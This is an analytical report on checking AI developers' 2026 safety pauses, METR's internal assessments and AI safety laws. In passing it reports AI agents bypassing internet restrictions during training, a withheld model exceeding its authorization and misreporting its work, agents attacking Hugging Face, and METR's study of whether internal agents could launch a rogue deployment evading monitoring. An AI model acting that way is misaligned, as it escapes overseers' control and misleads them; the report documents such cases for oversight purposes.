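On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, which quotes the company's post, says OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) wrote that the company was pausing its frontier training efforts, but OpenAI's own wording was narrower, because the two-week pause did not cover pretraining or models not intended for release.

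OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement, so it evidently kept preparing the model for release. In a September post, *Path to Astra*, the company said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. These dates come from OpenAI, and no outside body appears to have confirmed them.

The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. OpenAI responded by pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities. If it does, OpenAI could have continued any training that did not involve tools.

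Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI had paused training "briefly" and had "only recently" resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg gave no restart date, but if training restarted in early November, the pause lasted about six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI may have largely finished training GPT-6.2 before the pause, trained it after the restart, or used methods that the pause did not cover. The dates of GPT-6.2's training would show how much work the pause stopped.

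In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI did not launch a model under that name, but outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 is the same model with further training, which would be a sensible way to correct those faults.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. If GPT-6.2 took its place, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer. They then got a stronger product than GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with less text. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement,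 and OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted a delay without any lasting loss of capability.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card has a section on internal deployment and a log of changes. An outsider could look there for any account of how staff used GPT-6.1 after the company withheld it.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Going by the months alone, the delay could be anywhere from 32 to 91 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay.

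He also said the extra time had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway. If most were outdated software on test machines, fixing them would have done little to prevent someone from stealing a model.

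The announcement concerns pretraining, so Anthropic can still run its existing models, train them further and design the next one. Reuters also reports that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. To check whether that release is compatible with the pause, a reader would need the dates of the pause and Anthropic's definition of a general release.

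The 14-day wait is a promise about how Anthropic will use future models, and its research with older models can continue during that time. According to Reuters, Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The wait is not yet known to have applied, and when it does, outsiders will not be able to see which model Anthropic's researchers are using.

Outsiders can at least check whether Anthropic formalizes the promise. Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". If the next version of the Responsible Scaling Policy includes the wait, names someone responsible for it, and sets a rule for exceptions, Anthropic will find it harder to drop the commitment quietly.

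### Sceptical and favourable readings

Sceptics can point to other reasons for the pauses. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was considering a slowdown just as it ran short of computing power. Heavy use of Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company gives up less by pausing training if its paying customers need the same chips. The shortage could help explain the September pause, but not the August one, which came before Astra launched.

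Withholding GPT-6.1 may also have been ordinary quality control. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company with no interest in safety might have withheld it too. The companies also had reasons to look responsible to investors. Both had filed confidentially for a share listing earlier in 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), though OpenAI later postponed its plans until 2027.

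The favourable reading of the pauses rests partly on the companies' earlier positions. In July the Future of Life Institute complained that developers supported a pause only if rivals in several countries stopped at the same time, and that none had promised to move first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced pauses without waiting for others, and OpenAI did so while competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers.

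Falsely claiming to have paused training would also be risky. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development, and several safety staff have resigned. When Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might slow down, some of them described the meeting to Bloomberg. Staff this worried and this willing to talk would probably have contradicted a false claim that training had stopped. Anthropic now also has shareholders who could sue if it misled them.

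The favourable evidence makes it likely that the pauses happened. It is weaker evidence of how much progress the companies gave up, because few employees know the whole training schedule. Thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has to act because of events, in ways that aren't obvious from outside. This view probably applies to both companies.

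### The schedule outsiders cannot see

Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that Altman distinguished pacing from stopping. He meant that AI development should go more slowly than it otherwise might, if safety requires it. A claim to have done this depends on two dates:

> time given up = actual start date − start date without the safety decision

Outsiders can sometimes learn when a training run started, but the date it would have started without a safety delay is hypothetical. Suppose Anthropic delays its next training run for safety reasons and starts it on 3 January. If everything else had been ready on 15 November, the safety delay set the run back 49 days. If a late chip delivery would have held up the run until 20 December anyway, the safety delay set it back only 14 days.

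Starting a training run late may also delay the finished model by less than it delayed the start, because researchers can use the extra weeks to improve the training method. If six more weeks of work cut a run from 16 weeks to 13, the model would be ready only three weeks late. However, WPXI carried METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks represent as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

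The table lists a verdict on each claim as of early December 2026. It separates whether the event happened from whether the company gave anything up.

| Claim | Did it happen? | Did the company give anything up? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Cannot tell for certain; probably | Cannot tell | Computing logs showing which runs stopped and what the chips did instead |
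| OpenAI's September pause | Cannot tell for certain; probably | Cannot tell | Start and end dates, computing logs and the training dates of GPT-6.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Yes; no public release under that name | Probably a few weeks | The original release plan, and test results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Cannot tell yet | Cannot tell | Training schedules and chip bookings from before the decision, and testimony from the training team |
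| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No known case yet | Cannot tell | Dated records of which research jobs used the new model |

Developers could make future delays easier to check by giving an outside auditor their training schedules in advance. Altman said OpenAI already writes a safety case before certain large reinforcement-learning runs. If OpenAI added the planned start date and gave the safety case to an auditor before each run, the auditor could measure any later delay.

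A company might respond by registering start dates it never expected to meet, so that ordinary lateness looked like caution. The auditor could correct for this by checking how late runs started when the company did not delay them for safety. If those runs usually started three weeks late, the auditor would count a six-week safety delay as only about three weeks.

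## Checking with access inside the company

An evaluator inside a company can examine the training schedules, computing logs and unreleased models that outsiders never see. METR carried out several such assessments in 2026, and they answered some questions that public evidence leaves open. But the companies decided how much of the evidence METR could publish, so readers have to trust METR on much of what it found.

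### Four companies in one month

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work. It wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

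Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it can repeat the exercise on a regular schedule, whether or not a company has just released a model.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR had more independence this time than under some earlier arrangements, when it had needed a company's approval to publish.

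The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved its disclosures. A report on four companies would therefore look the same whether four or six had started. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was.

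METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a customer cannot learn from the report which of the four companies controls its agents best, although METR probably has an opinion.

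### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

On 8 May METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

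A small survey can mislead even when every response is accurate. Suppose none of the 20 employees who respond thinks a model could replace a junior researcher. Even if those 20 are a random sample, as many as 14% of all staff could still think so.

The more serious problem was that Anthropic's argument focused on AI that could fully automate research, but AI can also greatly speed up research while people remain in charge. METR pointed out that this could add to the risk. Six months later, METR reported that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

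METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had provided more evidence that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. A company that reaches the right conclusion with a weak argument may reuse that argument for a more capable model, when the conclusion is no longer true.

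According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also shown METR some of the evidence behind the report, including the questions it had put to staff in the survey, a review of the report done inside the company, and part of what its monitoring had found about whether research was speeding up. METR could therefore check Anthropic's summary of the survey against details the public did not have.

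METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections to the report, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its report after a critical review and leave the public with no sign that anything had been wrong.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed assessment of a single company ran from 12 August to 29 October. It examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. METR published the results on 5 November.

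Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, lists what METR could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, records of code and headcount, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few relevant items it considered too sensitive.

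METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which does not account for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of what models can do.

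The index focuses on tasks whose answers testers can verify, so it may overstate progress on work that is harder to check. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the estimate could also be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

The choice of starting date also affects the result. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview earlier in the year, it found that growth had risen 1.9-fold if it split the trend at Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it split the trend at the next model, Opus 4.6.

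Access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The unreleased models make it very hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, which Thezvi notes someone could argue if they saw only the released models.

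METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but outsiders cannot confidently rule out that cause for the similar bend in OpenAI's log-perplexity.

METR found no sign that shortages of data, computing power or new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the assessment had lasted two weeks instead of 11, METR might have published one of the views it later abandoned.

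### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae reports that METR's best guess is about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. People still direct the work and mainly use AI as an assistant.

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into answering, and a company does not speed up 12-fold just because each employee does.

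Suppose an experiment takes a researcher three days of work and two days of waiting for computers. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, the experiment takes 2.25 days instead of five, so research is only about 2.2 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar estimate about an earlier claim. It calculated that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and it doubted that staff had really sped up that much.

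Public evidence had already suggested a large effect. Anthropic had said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with him. His calculation covers individual researchers' output, so outsiders could not tell from it how much faster the company's models were improving.

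METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment came to believe there was one, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that some disagreement remained. Readers cannot see most of what persuaded them, but the fact that it persuaded sceptics is some evidence that it was strong.

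### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic judges the risk from automated research against a threshold of "dramatic acceleration," which Redwood Research describes as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

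METR compared the public version of that report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by the news site KSL. Timing may explain part of the understatement, since Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. But METR's wording refers to the pace at the time. An outsider with only the public version could not have made METR's comparison.

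Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work. She said that, from her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Whether she is right depends partly on which baseline Anthropic uses for its current pace. METR's figure of about two is relative to Anthropic's own past pace. In August, Anthropic used the pace it would have had without AI as the baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach because not all of the acceleration comes from AI.

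The table shows the difference if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. For example, if Anthropic is moving at twice its past rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, it would be moving at 1.2 times its past rate, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

| Current pace, compared with the past | Pace without AI | How much faster AI makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.06 | 1.23 times |
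| 1.9 (the index) | 1.18 | 1.61 times |
| 2.0 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.20 | 1.67 times |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's range) | 1.40 | 2.14 times |

By this calculation, AI would have doubled Anthropic's pace only if Anthropic were moving at about 2.7 times its past rate. That rate is well above METR's central estimate but within the range METR considers possible. The calculation ignores any help Anthropic got from AI before October 2025. Including it would raise every figure in the last column.

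The answer matters because crossing the threshold can require Anthropic to get outside review and, in some circumstances, to delay its work. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, would have to decide which comparison counts.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders could check a future announcement only if Anthropic stated which pace it uses for comparison, how it measures the effect of AI, and how recent its data are.

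### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's overall conclusions about risk depended on redacted evidence, but METR was free to publish them and to disclose that dependence.

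In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the causes of the acceleration were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

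Earlier in the year, in its review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) had judged redactions by four criteria:

- how much the company removed
- whether its stated reasons were good
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether the missing material affected the conclusions

The November redactions were severe by the first and last of these. The reasons for them are strongest where rivals could learn from the evidence how to train models more efficiently. They are weaker for a summary figure, such as the rough share of the acceleration due to each cause, which would do little to help a rival reproduce the acceleration.

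The public has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR said that its report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table at least shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

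Anthropic could also let more people see METR's full report without publishing it. Thezvi thinks Congress should ask for it, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers or government experts could then check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals. Still, only a few people outside Anthropic would have examined the evidence, though they would not all work for METR.

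### Embedded evaluators

An 11-week assessment cannot show whether a company keeps its promises afterward. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

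Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its staff. The banking example shows that continuous access can work in a business with many secrets. But bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot send them away, whereas invited evaluators have only the powers the company gives them. This may be why Amodei also wants governments to require the practice of frontier developers.

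Some of METR's earlier work resembled a small, temporary version of this idea. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and METR published the results in March. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which one of its employees ran with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both tests found new weaknesses. But the evaluators had only this one task and did not check whether the companies kept their promises about training or release.

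McCandlish said that the assessment METR published in November was also separate from Anthropic's embedded-evaluator commitment and had begun well before it. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Sam Altman supported independent evaluators with employee-like access when Amodei first proposed them, and the news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. The White House accord that both companies later signed encourages similar steps. Outsiders should treat OpenAI's pledge as unfulfilled until the company says who its evaluators are, when they started and what they can see.

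Embedded evaluators could settle some questions that outsiders cannot. For example, an evaluator with access to the computing records could see whether a team had run the new model during Anthropic's promised 14-day wait. If the team had labelled the job as safety research, the evaluator could read the code and ask the researchers what the job was for. The evaluator could also check the original schedule of a delayed training run.

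This would help the public only if the evaluator could publish the answer. Under the terms of METR's assessment, Anthropic could have removed the details of the job, the model and the schedule. A company can protect those details and still let the evaluator publish a dated verdict of "kept", "broken" or "cannot tell", because rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how the company builds its models.

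Employee-like access also creates a security risk, because anyone who wants a company's secrets could try to steal them from the evaluator. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Even so, companies have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators can take away. Evaluators could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive records on the company's own computers.

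### How much assurance an assessment provides

METR's assessments differ so much in depth that calling them all "independent review" without further detail is misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification. At the highest level, the auditor's conclusions should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

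The May review belongs near the bottom of this scale because METR examined one section of one report, with the help of some extra documents. The Frontier Risk Report ranks higher because METR could test the companies' internal models itself and looked at each company's overall use of AI, though only over four weeks. The assessment of Anthropic's research was deeper still, drawing on interviews and a wide range of internal data.

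None of the three comes close to the top level, because METR depended on the companies for most of its information. During the November assessment, METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR thought they knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, so their help probably made the assessment more accurate. But if Anthropic had wanted to hide a training run, METR might never have known to ask about it.

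An auditor can guard against this by choosing which records to inspect and by comparing sources that the company would struggle to falsify together. Suppose a company says it stopped a large training run for six weeks. The auditor could check the computing logs against the data centre's electricity use and the training team's work records. If the logs show that the run stopped but electricity use never fell, either the logs are wrong or the chips were doing something else.

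Embedded evaluators could provide more assurance than any of METR's 2026 assessments, because they would be inside the company continuously. But if they could see only what the company chose to show them, they would be no better than METR at detecting deception.

### Who controls the evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who selects it, who decides what it may publish and who can end its access. METR is most independent in its funding. It relies on donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In August METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably afford to lose one company's tokens. Losing access to that company's internal models would be worse, because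 donors couldn't replace it.

The companies have more influence over who reviews them. Anthropic invited METR to carry out the November assessment, and an Anthropic employee initiated the earlier test of its monitoring. Anthropic chooses its outside reviewers, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust has power of approval. Its general promise on outside review is also loose. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports.

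A company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, even if everyone involved is honest. Events in 2026 suggest that Anthropic did not. In August, three months after METR had called part of Anthropic's risk report inadequate, the company gave METR access to far more of its records. METR then concluded that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, less than two months after Amodei had called for AI development to slow down. That finding was awkward for the company's public position, although it may have pleased investors who were considering its shares that month.

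| | Frontier Risk Report | November assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | METR's donors; companies supplied access and tokens | METR's donors; companies supplied access and tokens |
| Who selected? | The companies agreed to take part | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who decided what to publish? | METR, but companies could remove non-public information about themselves | METR for its overall conclusions; Anthropic could remove any non-public evidence |
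| Who controlled access? | Each company, which could leave silently before approving disclosures | Anthropic, which withheld a few items |

A reader commented beneath METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was true of the pilot, because a company could leave it without anyone noticing. It becomes less true once a company has publicly promised to host evaluators, since customers, investors and governments will expect to see the evaluators' reports.

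A company can strengthen the evaluator's position by publishing their agreement before the work begins. The agreement could run for a fixed period, such as two years, and require the company to give three months' notice before ending it early. The company could still withdraw, but the agreement could let the evaluator announce that its access had ended or shrunk, without giving the company's reasons.

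## What the law adds: penalties, audits and investor disclosure

A company can end an invited evaluator's access at any time, but it can't opt out of a law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has comparable rules with much larger fines. Developers must also not mislead their customers or, once they sell shares to the public, their investors.

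### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. That total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting computation out of pretraining.

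The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks from internal use. The company must then follow the framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card.

These duties cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law must also list the type of incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company could therefore break a promise about flattery or over-refusal without violating this part of the law.

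A company may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier draft of the law would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

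According to the same analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a long breach could cost more if a court counted each day or each model separately. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the act gives nobody the power to order a company to hold back a model.

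Employees may be a better check than the fine. The act bars developers from punishing employees who have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General. An employee who knew a promised safety test never took place could report it without waiting for the company to invite an auditor. But this protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from it. An engineer who schedules training runs might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

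Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. An attack that injures nobody, like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, would usually count only if the agents had deceived their own developer to get round its controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies.

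### New York and Illinois

New York's original law was stricter than California's, but the final version is closer to California's. According to the National Law Review, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

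*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and largely kept the main transparency duties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Pozza and colleagues point out that New York remains stricter than California on incidents, which developers must disclose within 72 hours. The state's Department of Financial Services will house a new oversight office. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking, which could let officials add detail without a new statute.

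Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. California's law requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors, but a company that hardly uses them can comply by saying so. Companies could not opt out of the Illinois audits, whereas each METR assessment depends on the company's agreement.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives more detail on how to do this. Companies that sign the code promise to write a framework, follow it, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't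 sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article based on Reuters reporting, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at almost $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. The maximum in 2027 would be at least $1 billion, because it would be based on 2026 revenue, which was about $33 billion in the first nine months.

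| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | Under the code, a summary if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Companies that sign the code promise to; the Act requires all covered developers to manage the risk |
| Who may see the evidence? | The public sees redacted documents; the state sees summaries on internal use | The public sees redacted documents; the state receives incident reports | The AI Office sees full reports and can demand more |
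| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Must it disclose the tradeoff? | No | No | No, though the AI Office could ask |

### Risks and safeguards without the tradeoff

A developer could comply with California's law without revealing that it had rejected a safer version of its model. The developer must report the risks of the version it releases and the steps it took under its framework, but it doesn't have to report the capability it gave up, the requests its filters wrongly blocked, or how other versions scored.

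New York's amendment repeats almost word for word California's statement that the legislature intends to create more transparency and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. Neither legislature set out to decide how much capability a developer should give up.

The European code comes closer. In its report to the AI Office, a developer describes how the versions it sells or uses differ in their risks and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. A regulator could learn a good deal from this about the company's rule for choosing. The requirement does not cover versions that the company built and then abandoned. The Commission can demand further documents and could ask for those versions' scores, but the public would probably not see them.

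The omission is understandable. Lawmakers wanted to prevent catastrophes, and a dangerous model can cause one no matter how much its developer gave up to make it slightly safer. But the omission leaves regulators unable to judge whether the developer could have done more.

### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks can penalize the more careful company. Suppose Company A promises that outside testers will spend 400 hours attacking a model's safeguards before each release, then releases a model after 380 hours. Company B promises "appropriate" testing and releases a similar model after 10 hours. Company A has broken its framework and could owe California up to $1 million, while Company B can argue that 10 hours was appropriate. Company A's lawyers would probably advise it to remove the 400-hour figure from its framework.

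California's act contains several partial remedies. A company's framework must cover all ten subjects, and the company must review it every year. If Company A deletes its 400-hour rule, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would then learn of the change, though it might already be in force.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its framework. If Company B falsely claimed that its testing was exhaustive, the Attorney General could sue even though the company's framework promised very little. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could cover an executive's essay. A company that falsely claimed to have delayed training to manage catastrophic risk might well violate it. However, the act exempts statements, including optimistic ones,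 that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

The act sets no minimum level of precision and doesn't require an official to approve a framework. The European code goes further by asking developers to define measurable levels of risk and explain why those levels suit the model. The Commission can also conclude that a developer has failed to manage the risk even if the developer followed its own framework. In Illinois, Company B would easily pass an audit that checked only whether it had followed its own framework, so audits would help much more if auditors also had to judge whether the framework was adequate.

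Companies can also leave their more ambitious promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. Thezvi takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework as evidence that the company will make "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'". An innocent explanation is that a company needs room to experiment with ideas it isn't ready to be fined over.

A court might not accept this separation. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that definition. The Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with both documents. If Anthropic adds its 14-day wait to either one, cutting the wait short could break the law.

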